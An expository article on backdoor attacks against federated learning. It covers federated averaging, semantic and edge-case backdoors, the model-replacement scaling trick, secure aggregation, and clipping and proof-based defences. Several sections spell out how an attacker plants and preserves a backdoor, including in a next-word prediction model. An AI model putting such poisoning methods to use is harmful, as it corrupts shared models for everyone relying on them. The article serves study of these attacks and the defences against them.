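# Backdoor attacks on federated learning and why the server cannot tell whether the global model is poisoned

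## Federated learning, backdoors and what the server sees

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. A central server sends out the model, each owner trains it for a while on its own data, and the server merges the results. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term with mobile phones in mind. The photographs and messages on phones make good training material, but they are private and bulky, and a company may prefer never to collect them. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's recognition of the phrase "Hey Siri" among the products that use the method. It also describes a smaller-scale version in which the participants are hospitals, banks or other organisations.

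The data never leave their owners, so nobody else checks them. A participant can plant a backdoor by training on false examples or by sending back an update that did not come from honest training. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the shared model give the attacker's chosen answer on certain inputs and behave normally on the rest. Researchers have proposed many defences, but none lets the server confirm that its model is clean, for reasons that are partly mathematical and partly practical.

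### One round of federated averaging

The owners of the data are the clients, and the model they train together is the global model. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the global model $w^t$, which is a long list of numbers, the weights. The server selects a set $S_t$ of clients and sends $w^t$ to each of them. Client $i$ has $n_i$ training examples. It splits them into small batches and, for each batch $b$, shifts its copy of the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the error on that batch:

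$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of the error, $\nabla \ell$ is its gradient, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. After a few passes through its data the client has a local model $w_i^t$. It returns the update $\Delta_i^t = w_i^t - w^t$, the difference between the model it now has and the one it received. The server then takes a weighted average of the updates and adds it to the old model:

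$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{n_i}{n_{S_t}}\, \Delta_i^t, \qquad n_{S_t} = \sum_{i \in S_t} n_i$$

The total $n_{S_t}$ counts the training examples of all the selected clients, so a client with more data has more influence on the global model. Suppose three clients have 100, 300 and 600 photographs, and one of the model's weights is 2.00. The clients return updates of +0.50, −0.10 and +0.10 for that weight. The server adds 0.1 × 0.50, 0.3 × (−0.10) and 0.6 × 0.10 for a total of 0.08, so the weight becomes 2.08.

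McMahan and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two digit recognisers gave a bad model when the two had started from different random weights, but a better model than either one alone when they had started from the same weights. In federated averaging, every client in a round starts from the same $w^t$. The server weights each client's model by the amount of data the client reports, and a client can claim more than it has. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that re-tests attacks and defences under common conditions, therefore counts every client equally.

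For federated learning on phones, Avent and colleagues give typical figures of a million to ten billion devices in the population, 50 to 5,000 in any one round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds before the model converges. A given phone will probably take part only once, so the server has no record of its past behaviour. A federation of organisations has perhaps 2 to 100 clients, and most of them take part in every round.

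When a round ends, the server has the old model, the new one and, in the plainest form of the protocol, each client's update. Some systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), which proposes a detector for malicious updates, makes the usual assumption that the server observes updates and protocol metadata but no raw client data, and it requires no trusted reference dataset. Some other defences assume that the server keeps clean data, and Dao and colleagues object that this conflicts with the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. The objection is strongest where the clean data would have to come from the clients. The server can always test on public data, but that data may not resemble what is on people's phones. An attacker who controls a selected client can inspect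 the whole model, because the server sends all of its weights to every client it selects.

### Why honest clients disagree

Data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Client data are non-i.i.d. because each client's examples come from one person, one place and one stretch of time. Avent and colleagues give each client $i$ its own distribution $P_i(x, y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$, and list the ways two clients can differ. The inputs may differ, as when people write the same word with a different slant. The mix of labels may differ, as with kangaroos, which are found mainly in Australia and in zoos. The same label can cover inputs that look different, since parked cars have snow on them in winter only in some regions. The same input can also deserve different labels, since people disagree about which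 word should come next in a sentence. Some clients also have far more data than others.

Differences in the clients' data show up in their updates. An honest client in a town with green taxis will push the weights in a direction that hardly any other client does.

Experiments mostly reproduce the effect artificially. Researchers often use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and divide it among simulated clients in random proportions. A parameter of the Dirichlet distribution controls how uneven the split is, with smaller values making it more uneven. Dao and colleagues found published studies using values from 0.2 to 0.9. Such splits mainly vary the mix of labels. Avent and colleagues considered it an open question how clients differ in real deployments, so a defence that copes with simulated variety has passed an easier test than its results may suggest. Datasets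 with a natural division, such as handwriting sorted by writer, partly address this problem.

### Green cars and birds

Suppose the clients are training an image classifier and an attacker wants it to label green cars as birds. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues carried out this attack on CIFAR-10 in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). The trigger, the feature of an input that activates the backdoor, is green paint on a car. The target label, the output the attacker wants, is "bird". The model should still label red cars as cars and sparrows as birds.

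That last condition separates a backdoor from plain sabotage. An attack that ruins the model on all inputs usually shows up in the standard performance figures, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology notes in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). A backdoor attacker deliberately keeps those figures intact. *FedSurrogate* (2026), another proposed defence, includes in its definition of the attacker the aim of preserving accuracy on clean data so that basic validation finds nothing.

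Two numbers describe the outcome of an attack. Main-task accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that receive the target label. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used green cars as a trigger. They found 30 in CIFAR-10, gave 27 to the attacker for training, and made 1,000 rotated and cropped test images from the other three. Three cars are a small sample for estimating a success rate. Computing the rate also requires knowing the trigger, so the experimenter can do it but the server cannot.

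A high attack success rate does not prove tampering either. A classifier trained without any attacker will still label some triggered images as birds, if only because some of them do show birds. The rate can be much higher when the attacker optimises the trigger against the current model. Dao and colleagues tested such triggers on CIFAR-10 and saw success rates of up to 60% before any poisoning had begun, because the optimisation had found a weakness already in the model.

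Backdoors differ in what triggers them. A pixel-pattern backdoor responds to a small mark in the digital image, such as a square of coloured pixels in one corner. The attacker might add the mark to training images of green cars and label them "bird", and must later add the same mark to any image the model should get wrong. A semantic backdoor responds to something in the scene itself, such as a car's paint, so the model misclassifies even unedited photographs taken by people who have no part in the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reasonably consider semantic backdoors strictly more powerful, because an attacker who can edit the image when the model is used could often fool a model with no backdoor just as well. They also planted semantic backdoors in a next-word prediction model, which then finished a chosen sentence with a word the attacker had picked.

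An edge-case backdoor uses inputs that are natural but rare, such as green cars of a make that hardly anybody has photographed. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan et al., 2020) defines it by a set of examples whose inputs each have probability at most $p$ under the natural distribution, where $p$ is small but greater than zero. The definition excludes $p = 0$ because inputs that never occur are easier to recognise as foreign. One of the paper's examples is Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks.

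A backdoor triggered by rare inputs can be better protected from later honest training, though the evidence is mixed. On handwritten characters, Dao and colleagues found that an edge-case backdoor kept a success rate above 50% for 198 rounds after the attack stopped, compared with 48 rounds for a fixed pixel pattern. On CIFAR-10, the pixel pattern lasted longer, at 263 rounds, while the edge-case backdoor never got much above 50%.

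### Poisoned data and poisoned models

The attacker can use data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the client's training data, for example by adding photographs of green cars labeled "bird" to the phone's storage. The official training program then trains the model on them. In model poisoning, the attacker also controls the training program and the update, and can return any list of numbers.

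The extra control makes model poisoning much more effective than data poisoning. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a data poisoner with 20% by using model replacement, a model-poisoning method that enlarges the malicious update so that it survives the averaging. Wang and colleagues later showed that data poisoning, which had seemed too weak to matter in federated learning after this result, can succeed if the backdoor is an edge case.

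The server needs different remedies for model poisoning and data poisoning. Existing cryptographic tools could, in principle, let a client prove that it ran the prescribed program, which would rule out model poisoning. This proof would not prevent data poisoning, in which the client runs the program correctly on poisoned photographs.

### Five tasks that are easy to confuse

Papers on defence often speak of "detecting backdoors" or "defending against" them, and these phrases cover several different jobs.

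Flagging malicious updates means examining each client's update and deciding whether to include it in the average. FedMAST, the detector in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, uses 22 structural features of each update and six measures of how it drifts. Researchers score detectors by precision, the share of flagged updates that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious updates that the detector flags.

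How accurately a defence identifies malicious updates can be a poor guide to whether the global model is backdoored, as results from Dao and colleagues show. Multi-Krum, a rule that keeps the updates closest to one another, had precision and recall of about 82% against IBA, an attack with an optimised trigger, yet the trigger still worked every time. (Part of that success may not have required poisoning, for the reason given above, and the experimenters had told Multi-Krum how many malicious updates to expect.) Against an attack that divides a trigger among several clients, a detector named BackdoorIndicator caught every malicious update, although about 86% of the updates it flagged were honest. The attack success rate was 2.1%, compared with 37.8% under plain averaging. Other tools test the model directly. NIST describes one that trains a second classifier to tell backdoored models from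 clean ones, which requires first building thousands of models to train on.

Some methods try to reconstruct the trigger as well as detect whether the model has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, the first of these, searches for the pattern that most reliably makes the model assign test images to a given class. According to NIST, such methods generally assume that the trigger is a fixed pattern in a fixed place. Green paint on a car doesn't fit this assumption because its shape and position vary from image to image.

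To remove the backdoor, the server prunes parts of the finished model or trains it further until the hidden rule is gone. It can do this without a diagnosis, but then it has little information about what to remove. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a method of this type, gives the lack of knowledge about trigger patterns as a main reason why cleaning a federated model is hard. Someone still has to check afterwards whether the cleaning worked.

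The server can limit a backdoor's effect without detecting it. It can cap the size of every update or add random noise, which restricts what any client can do, malicious or not. NIST judges that these measures help to some extent, but usually reduce accuracy and do not fully solve the problem. Another defense of this kind is a certificate, a proof that a particular prediction would survive any attack up to a stated size.

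Only a decision about the global model settles whether it is poisoned, and finding it poisoned takes less evidence than finding it clean. One trigger that demonstrably works would be strong evidence of a backdoor, though it would not show who or what put it there. To declare the model clean, the server would have to rule out every trigger an attacker might have chosen, and perhaps none of the evidence available to it is enough for that. It could examine the updates, which are the only way a client can insert a backdoor, or the model's behaviour on test inputs. It could also examine the weights, which determine the model's output for every possible input and so must contain any backdoor.

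## How one client's backdoor enters the global model

A client can change the global model only through the server's average, where its update is one among many. In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, when an attacker trained on mislabelled examples and returned the result unaltered, averaging cancelled most of its contribution, and later rounds of honest training soon removed the rest. But the server averages whatever numbers it receives, so an attacker can send an update large enough to survive the averaging.

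### Dilution and the scale factor

Suppose the model has a single weight of 1.0, and the server averages the updates from ten clients equally. Training is nearly finished, so the nine honest clients send small updates that roughly cancel out. The attacker has found that at a weight of 1.4 the model would contain the backdoor and still do its ordinary job. If the attacker sends the difference of 0.4, the server divides it by ten and the weight rises only to 1.04. To reach 1.4, the attacker multiplies the difference by ten and sends 4.0, which the server divides back down to 0.4.

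The same calculation works for a real model, with one factor applied to every weight. In the notation of federated averaging, let the attacker be client $a$ and let $X$ be the model it wants the server to end up with. It sends

$$\Delta_a^t = \gamma\,(X - w^t), \qquad \gamma = \frac{n_{S_t}}{n_a}$$

The scale factor $\gamma$ is the inverse of the attacker's share in the average. Putting this update into the server's formula gives

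$$w^{t+1} = X + \sum_{i \in S_t,\; i \neq a} \frac{n_i}{n_{S_t}}\, \Delta_i^t$$

The old global model cancels out of the equation, so the new global model is the attacker's model plus what the honest clients contributed in that round. This is why the attack is called model replacement.

The replacement is clean only if the honest updates sum to nearly zero, which is roughly true near convergence. Early in training, the honest clients all need the same basic patterns, so their updates point the same way and add up. Later, the updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each client's data and cancel. If the nine honest updates in the example summed to 0.5 instead of zero, the weight would end at 1.45. The error is never larger than the step an ordinary round would have taken, but that step is large in the first rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that a federated model keeps receiving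 updates throughout its deployment, so the period near convergence has no fixed end and the attacker does not need precise timing.

To replace the global model exactly, the attacker must also know its own share in the average, which depends on how many clients the server combines and how much data they report. Wang and colleagues describe this requirement as near-perfect knowledge. A backdoor can work with less knowledge. In the word-prediction experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, factors below the exact one still gave high backdoor accuracy, and larger factors did not break the global model. In the example, a factor of five would bring the weight to 1.2. Only an experiment can show whether the backdoor works at that weight.

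The algebra assumes that there is a model $X$ that contains the backdoor and still performs well on the main task. Large neural networks have spare capacity, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggested that this makes room for a backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with one network at half its usual width and another at double, and the wider network was easier to backdoor. A server could use a smaller network to make backdoors harder to insert, but it would lose some accuracy on the main task.

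Finally, the server has to apply the update unchanged. A server that caps the size of every update would reduce the 4.0, and much of the later argument about defences starts from that fact.

### The first demonstration

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried model replacement on two tasks. The first was image classification on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, ten of them in each round. The semantic triggers were green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a vertically striped wall. The server moved the global model by a tenth of the average update, so each client's update had a weight of one hundredth, and the attacker had to scale its update by 100 to replace the global model exactly.

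The second task was next-word prediction, and each client held one Reddit user's posts from November 2017. There were 83,293 users, with an average of 247 posts each, and 100 of them took part in each round. The scaling factor was again 100. In one case, the attacker wanted the model to finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

In the main test, the experimenters ran five honest rounds, let one attacker submit one update in the sixth, and used only honest clients for the rest of the 100 rounds. Backdoor accuracy, their name for the attack success rate, reached almost 100% immediately and then declined, while main-task accuracy did not change. A data-poisoning attacker who also submitted only one update failed to introduce the backdoor. One malicious update could also introduce ten word-prediction backdoors at once. Immediately afterwards, each worked at least 90% of the time, and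 main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%. The update had to be larger for each backdoor added.

In the image experiment, the experimenters moved every CIFAR-10 photograph with the trigger feature to the attacker. This gave the attacker one advantage, since no honest client trained on a correctly labelled green car. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that the attack also works without this arrangement, but that the backdoor then disappears sooner.

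In another experiment, attackers controlled a fixed share of the clients and waited for the server to pick them. On word prediction, controlling 0.01% of the clients, or about eight of 83,293 users, was enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. The server picks 100 users a round, so on average it would pick a user from this group only about once in 100 rounds. The result must therefore rest on very few submissions whose effect then stays in the model.

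It is less clear how many clients a data poisoner would need for the same result. The preprint's introduction gives 400 of 80,000 clients (0.5%), but its results section gives 2.5%, which would be about 2,000. The abstract that Bagdasaryan and colleagues published in 2020 makes the comparison without a number. Model replacement clearly needed fewer clients than data poisoning, but these figures leave open whether it needed 50 or 250 times fewer.

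### Why some backdoors fade and others last

After the attack, each honest client keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the error on its own examples. If those examples include correctly labelled green cars, the backdoor causes errors on them, so the client's training directly counteracts it. If no honest client has a green car, the backdoor adds no error for their training to reduce. The backdoor can still fade as a side effect, because training on ordinary inputs also changes the weights that produce it, but this may be slow.

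The single weight shows how much the difference matters. Say that each honest round undoes a fraction $r$ of the distance between the weight and 1.0. A replacement that put the weight at 1.4 leaves a displacement after $k$ rounds of

$$0.4\,(1-r)^k$$

If $r$ is 10%, about 0.05 of the displacement is left after 20 rounds. If $r$ is 1%, about 0.33 is left, and the backdoor may well still work. These rates are invented for illustration. In a real model, $r$ depends on how often honest clients' data resemble the trigger and how large their steps still are.

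Experiments support the idea that a backdoor's success depends on its trigger and on when it is planted. In the image task, the striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect this is because green cars are closer to the honest clients' data. In the word-prediction task, backdoors on common openings such as "like driving" faded faster than backdoors on unusual ones, although even the "like driving" backdoor kept working for more than 20 rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted very early disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. Honest updates cancel each other out, which lets a replacement succeed and also protects the backdoor afterwards.

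Backdoors in word-prediction models can last a long time because of how these models store words. Each word in the vocabulary has its own set of weights, called an embedding, and embeddings make up 94% of the model's weights. A client changes only the embeddings of words that occur in its own text, so if the trigger sentence uses words that hardly anybody writes, few clients will change the embeddings the backdoor depends on.

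A rare trigger also requires a smaller change to the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues treated the update needed to plant "pasta from Astoria is delicious" as one long vector and measured its length as 53.3. When they replaced "is", which occurs 8.6 million times in the Reddit data, with "tastes", which occurs about 11,000 times, the length fell to 26.7. If a model has seldom seen a context, the attacker has no strong prediction to overturn. A rare target word had the opposite effect, and replacing "delicious" with "palatable" raised the length to 89.5.

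Most of these explanations came after the results. Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test by varying who held the rare examples. The attacker first held all of them, then half, with the other half correctly labeled and shared among about 2% of the honest clients. In a third condition, the attacker held a tenth and about 5% of the honest clients held the rest. On all five tasks, the attack weakened as honest clients held more of the examples. It was still fairly strong when the split was even, so the backdoor can survive even when a few honest clients hold correctly labeled copies of the rare examples.

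Backdoor accuracy in real models does not follow the smooth curve of the single-weight example. On CIFAR-10, it dropped soon after the attack and then climbed again with no further malicious updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that the attacker's model lay close to the old global model, in a region where most neighbouring models had no backdoor. Honest training first moved the global model out of that region and later brought it to another model in which the backdoor worked. Even a server that knew the trigger and tested for it during the dip could have concluded that the danger was over. The comparison by Dao and colleagues also suggests that rarity does not fully explain how long a backdoor lasts, since the edge-case backdoor outlasted the pixel pattern on handwriting but not on CIFAR-10.

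### Edge-case backdoors by data poisoning

An attacker may not need the scale factor if honest training barely undoes its updates, because averaging makes each update small but small updates in the same direction accumulate. In the single-weight example, suppose the attacker takes part every tenth round and sends an honest-looking, unscaled update towards 1.4, which moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance. If the nine rounds in between each undo 10% of the displacement, the weight never gets past about 1.06. If they each undo 1%, it settles at about 1.2, and if they undo nothing, it gradually approaches 1.4.

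This is the opening that Wang and colleagues used. Their basic attacker is a data poisoner with a mixture of ordinary examples and mislabelled rare ones. They tested it on five tasks:

| Data and task | Clients in total | Clients per round | Rare inputs and their false label | Share of attackers implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, objects | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes as "truck" | 1% |
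| EMNIST, handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | Sevens from old Swedish church records as "1" | 0.33% |
| ImageNet, objects | 1,000 | 10 | People in traditional Cretan dress as an unrelated class | 2.5% |
| Sentiment140, mood of tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as "negative" | 1% |
| Reddit, next word | 80,000 | 100 | Sentences about Athens completed with an unfavourable word | 0.1% |

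The last column is calculated from their set-up, in which one attacker took part in every tenth round, or every fourth for ImageNet. It gives the share of clients that would have to be attackers for one to appear that often if the server chose clients at random. (For Reddit, the appendix to the preprint gives 10 clients per round instead of 100, which would make the share 1%.) Wang and colleagues summarise their requirement as 0.5 to 1% of all clients. By this calculation, the ImageNet experiment needed more than that and the handwriting experiment less. They tried the more realistic arrangement, a random pool of attackers, only on CIFAR-10, with pools between 0.5% and 5%. Smaller pools and rarer appearances slowed the attack, but the backdoor still entered the model if training lasted long enough.

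The published paper plots success rates over several hundred rounds but gives no final figure for any task. Its text supports the more modest conclusion that data poisoning can plant a backdoor in each of these five settings. Every run began from a partly trained model, which helped the attacker by avoiding the large honest updates of the first rounds. The CIFAR-10 model, for instance, already classified 77.68% of test images correctly. The backdoor test sets were also small. For the Southwest planes, Wang and colleagues made 196 test images by rotating 49 photographs.

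### How many clients an attacker can control

One per cent of the clients means two simulated clients in the CIFAR-10 experiment and ten million phones in a population of a billion. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), two of whose authors worked at Google, objected that research on poisoning had overlooked this difference in scale. The strongest attacks in the literature assumed that up to 25% of clients were malicious, and some defences assumed up to 50%. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million Android devices.

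Shejwalkar and colleagues studied untargeted poisoning, which tries to make the model worse on all inputs. They measured how much an attacker could lower accuracy with what they considered practical shares of malicious clients, 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Under plain averaging, data poisoning lowered accuracy on a handwriting dataset from 83.4% to 81.4%, and model poisoning lowered it to 73.4%. They call plain averaging highly robust based on results like these. That seems fair for data poisoning but is harder to justify for model poisoning, where one client in 10,000 caused a ten-point loss. They also report that plain averaging was the only rule deployed applications used at the time. Their case for simple defences is stronger, because once the server used one, even 1% of malicious clients lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings.

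These results do not show that backdoors fail at realistic numbers, because they measure lost accuracy, which a backdoor is supposed to leave alone. They do help show which attacks are practical. The 0.5 to 1% that Wang and colleagues give for edge-case data poisoning is five to ten times the practical share proposed for data poisoning, so that attack looks hard to mount at phone scale unless the attacker can wait for a very long time. Model replacement looks more feasible, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 50% backdoor accuracy on Reddit with a share of 0.01%, exactly what Shejwalkar and colleagues allow a model poisoner.

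The share of clients an attacker controls may be the wrong measure for model replacement, since a single selected client can be enough. By the typical figures in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, the largest training runs select 5,000 phones in each of 10,000 rounds, or 50 million selections in total. In a population of a billion phones, an attacker would need to control about 20 to expect one selection. The smallest runs select 50 phones in each of 500 rounds, or 25,000 in total, so the attacker would need about 40,000 phones. Both numbers are far below 1% of the population, though a selection in the early rounds would do the attacker little good.

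In a federation of organisations, one compromised client can be a large share of the total. If ten hospitals train a model together, each is 10% of the clients and will probably take part in most rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in this setting because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. They also found data poisoning completely ineffective here, again measured by lost accuracy. Even if contracts and professional maintenance make an attack less likely, they give no reason to expect it to fail if a hospital does turn malicious or lose control of its machines.

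An attacker may not have to break into anybody's phone. Some systems let new participants join freely, so the attacker can create fake clients. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) puts the cost of 179 fake clients at $179 and of 170 compromised ones at $17,000. Each group made up about 5% of all clients, and the server capped the size of updates. The fake clients lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points and the compromised ones by 3.03, so the fake clients did about half the damage for roughly a hundredth of the price. These results measure lost accuracy and don't show how well fake clients plant backdoors, but they weaken the argument that malicious clients will be few because phones are hard to take over.

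For an attacker with only a few clients, the greater difficulty is probably the size of the update. To replace the global model exactly in a round of 5,000 equally weighted phones, the attacker must scale its update by a factor of 5,000. A smaller factor can work, but a single malicious update must still be large enough to have an effect after being averaged with thousands of honest ones. An update that large would stand out if the server could inspect each one individually.

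## Why secure aggregation hides the source of a backdoor

Under secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the clients' updates, which is all that federated averaging needs. The server therefore cannot inspect individual updates to find one that is unusually large.

Secure aggregation exists because clients' updates leak training data. In a word-prediction model, the embeddings that a client's update changes roughly show which words its owner has typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) gives this kind of leak as a reason for its protocol. From the sum of the updates, the server can tell that somebody in the round wrote a given word, but not who. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers have also reconstructed parts of clients' datasets from the gradients they submit.

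### Masks that cancel

Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 have updates of 2, 3 and 7 for one of the model's weights. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, called a mask, which the server does not know. The lower-numbered client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. All sums wrap around at 100, so 127 becomes 27 and −16 becomes 84. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 40, clients 1 and 3 share 85, and clients 2 and 3 share 21.

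| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +40 and +85 | 27 |
| 2 | 3 | −40 and +21 | 84 |
| 3 | 7 | −85 and −21 | 1 |

The server adds 27, 84 and 1 and gets 112, which wraps around to 12. Each mask enters the total once with a plus and once with a minus, so only 2 + 3 + 7 is left. For any number of clients, client $i$ with update $x_i$ sends

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j>i} s_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} s_{ji} \pmod R$$

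where $s_{ij}$ is the mask that clients $i$ and $j$ share and $R$ is the number at which sums wrap around.

The server learns nothing from the three messages except that the updates add up to 12. If the updates had been 4, 4 and 4, masks of 40, 83 and 20 would have produced the same messages. For any three updates that add up to 12, exactly 100 of the million possible sets of masks give 27, 84 and 1. The clients choose the masks at random, so these messages are equally likely for every combination of updates with that sum. Bonawitz and colleagues state the same result for any number of clients and for updates with any number of entries.

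Phones usually cannot contact one another directly, and exchanging a separate mask for every weight would take as much data as the update itself. Each pair of phones therefore runs a key exchange through the server to agree on a short secret that the server cannot work out. Both phones then use a pseudorandom generator to expand the secret into a long list of masks. The privacy of the updates now depends on standard cryptographic assumptions.

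Phones also drop out. If client 1 disappears after agreeing on its masks, the server receives 84 and 1 from the other clients, which add up to 85 instead of 10 because the masks they share with client 1, 40 and 85, no longer cancel. To prepare for this, every client splits its secret into shares and distributes them, so that a set number of the remaining clients can together help the server rebuild the missing masks. But if client 1's message was only late, the server would then have both the 27 and the masks, and could recover the 2. So each client adds one more mask of its own, and honest clients will help the server remove either a client's shared masks or its own mask, but never both.

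Dropouts slow the protocol down. In simulations with 500 clients, the server's computing time rose from about 2 seconds to 62 when a tenth of the clients dropped out. *LightSecAgg* (2021), which proposes a different design, calls rebuilding masks a major bottleneck when there are many clients.

Bonawitz and colleagues prove that secure aggregation reveals only the sum of honest clients' updates to the server. With suitable settings, this holds even if the server colludes with nearly a third of the clients. The proof covers only privacy, and a malicious client can mask any values. The server might detect an obviously malformed total and repeat the round with other clients, but Bonawitz and colleagues concede that it could easily miss a client that had merely doubled its values.

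### Two rounds with the same sum

Suppose that client 3 is malicious and its 7 is an enlarged update that carries a backdoor. In a different round, three honest clients send 4, 4 and 4. The server gets a total of 12 both times, so it cannot tell from the total which round was attacked.

The argument that the server cannot identify the attacker depends on two premises. The first is that the server learns nothing about the updates except their sum, which Bonawitz and colleagues proved given their cryptographic assumptions and the limit on conspirators. The second is that the same sum could arise with or without an attacker. Numbers that fit both cases always exist, because whatever two clients send, some third number completes the total, but honest training might never produce those numbers. If honest sums near convergence are always close to zero, for example, a sum of 12 is suspicious.

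How suspicious the sum looks depends on the attack. In the earlier example of model replacement, the attacker sent 4.0 to move the weight by 0.4. A server that saw the individual updates would notice one ten times larger than the change it produced. With only the sum, the server can compare the 0.4 change with those of earlier rounds. An edge-case data poisoner does not enlarge its update, so it disturbs the sum even less.

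Secure aggregation hides the attacker's identity more reliably than it hides the attack. The server sees only the sum of the clients' updates, and swapping the updates of any two clients leaves that sum unchanged, so even a sum that no honest round would produce does not point to a particular client. The server does know who took part in each round. In a federation of ten hospitals, it might notice that strange sums occur only when a certain hospital takes part, but a phone that takes part once leaves no such pattern. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that secure aggregation makes their attack easier because the server can neither detect anomalous updates nor trace them to a participant. If the server later found a backdoor, it could return to an earlier global model, but it would not know which client to exclude.

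### From an unknown attacker to an unknown backdoor

Hiding the individual updates does not by itself prevent the server from knowing whether its model is backdoored. The updates 2, 3 and 7 have the same sum as 4, 4 and 4, so if two rounds start from the same global model and receive these updates, they also end with the same model. The server cannot tell which set of updates produced that model, but the model behaves the same way in either case, including whether it labels green cars as birds.

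Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but the server still has all the global model's weights and can run the model on any input. The claim that the server cannot know whether the model is backdoored therefore also depends on the premise that examining the model does not settle the question. If a reliable test existed, the server could run it after every round and discard bad models without seeing any individual update. Some defences try to work this way. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), for example, asks clients to vote on the global model rather than on individual updates.

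Secure aggregation therefore deprives the server of whatever evidence the individual updates would have revealed. It also rules out most defences that compare updates with one another, since running them on encrypted updates would require general-purpose cryptography that takes a great deal of computation. The remaining defences either limit what a hidden update can do or reveal a little more than the sum of the updates.

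### Capping updates and adding noise

A server can limit the influence of every client by capping the length of its update, a step known as norm clipping. If $\lVert \Delta_i \rVert$ is the length of client $i$'s update and $M$ is the limit, clipping replaces the update with

$$\frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\; \lVert \Delta_i \rVert / M)}$$

Updates shorter than $M$ stay unchanged, and longer ones shrink to length $M$ without changing direction. In the single-weight example, a limit of 0.5 reduces the attacker's update from 4.0 to 0.5, so after averaging over ten clients it moves the weight from 1.0 to 1.05 instead of 1.4. The server can also add a little random noise to the average to blur any small changes a backdoor depends on.

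Early results were encouraging. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested a limit on the length of updates, and added noise, on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The backdoor made the model read certain people's sevens as ones. One attacker took part in every round and knew the limit, so it always sent an update just within it. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding noise at that limit weakened the backdoor further without much harm to the model.

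Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the sevens under attack. This was a fair criticism of earlier experiments, in which only the attacker held the trigger images, but it also meant that honest training kept working against the backdoor. Wang and colleagues responded with edge-case backdoors, which use examples that few or no honest clients have. In tests on photographs and tweets, with an attacker in every tenth round, clipping failed to stop either their data poisoner or a model poisoner that kept its updates within the clipping limit. Wang and colleagues suggest that the data poisoner succeeded by inserting part of the backdoor in each attack.

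Noise stopped the edge-case backdoor in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but it also lowered accuracy on the test set as a whole and on aeroplanes in particular. As the noise increased, accuracy fell most on correctly labelled Southwest planes, so the defence most harmed honest clients with unusual photographs.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) also reports a partial effect. Clipping left three word-prediction backdoors on Reddit with success rates of about 60 to 70%. On tweets, clipping reduced the rate to about 43%, and adding noise reduced it to about 35%. The noise in these experiments was too weak to give participants reasonable privacy, so it cannot replace secure aggregation.

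Clipping and noise give the server no new information, because it still receives only the sum of the updates. Noise is easy to combine with secure aggregation, since the server can add it after the masks have cancelled. Clipping is harder because the server has no access to individual updates. Each client would have to clip its own update before masking it, and a malicious client has no reason to do so.

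### Proving that a hidden update is small

A client could instead prove that its hidden update is within the limit. Bonawitz and colleagues considered this in 2017 and judged that one such proof would require more resources than the rest of their protocol. Two years later, Sun and colleagues still described efficient proofs as an open research area. Lycklama and colleagues then built RoFL, a system that adds the proofs to secure aggregation, and report that it can handle models of the size used in real deployments.

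RoFL uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment fixes a number without revealing it, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each client commits to its update and proves that the committed numbers are within the limit. The commitments can be added together, so those for 2, 3 and 7 combine into a commitment to 12. This helps the server check that the sum it unmasks comes from the same updates the proofs cover. Without such a check, a malicious client could prove that one update is within the limit and submit another.

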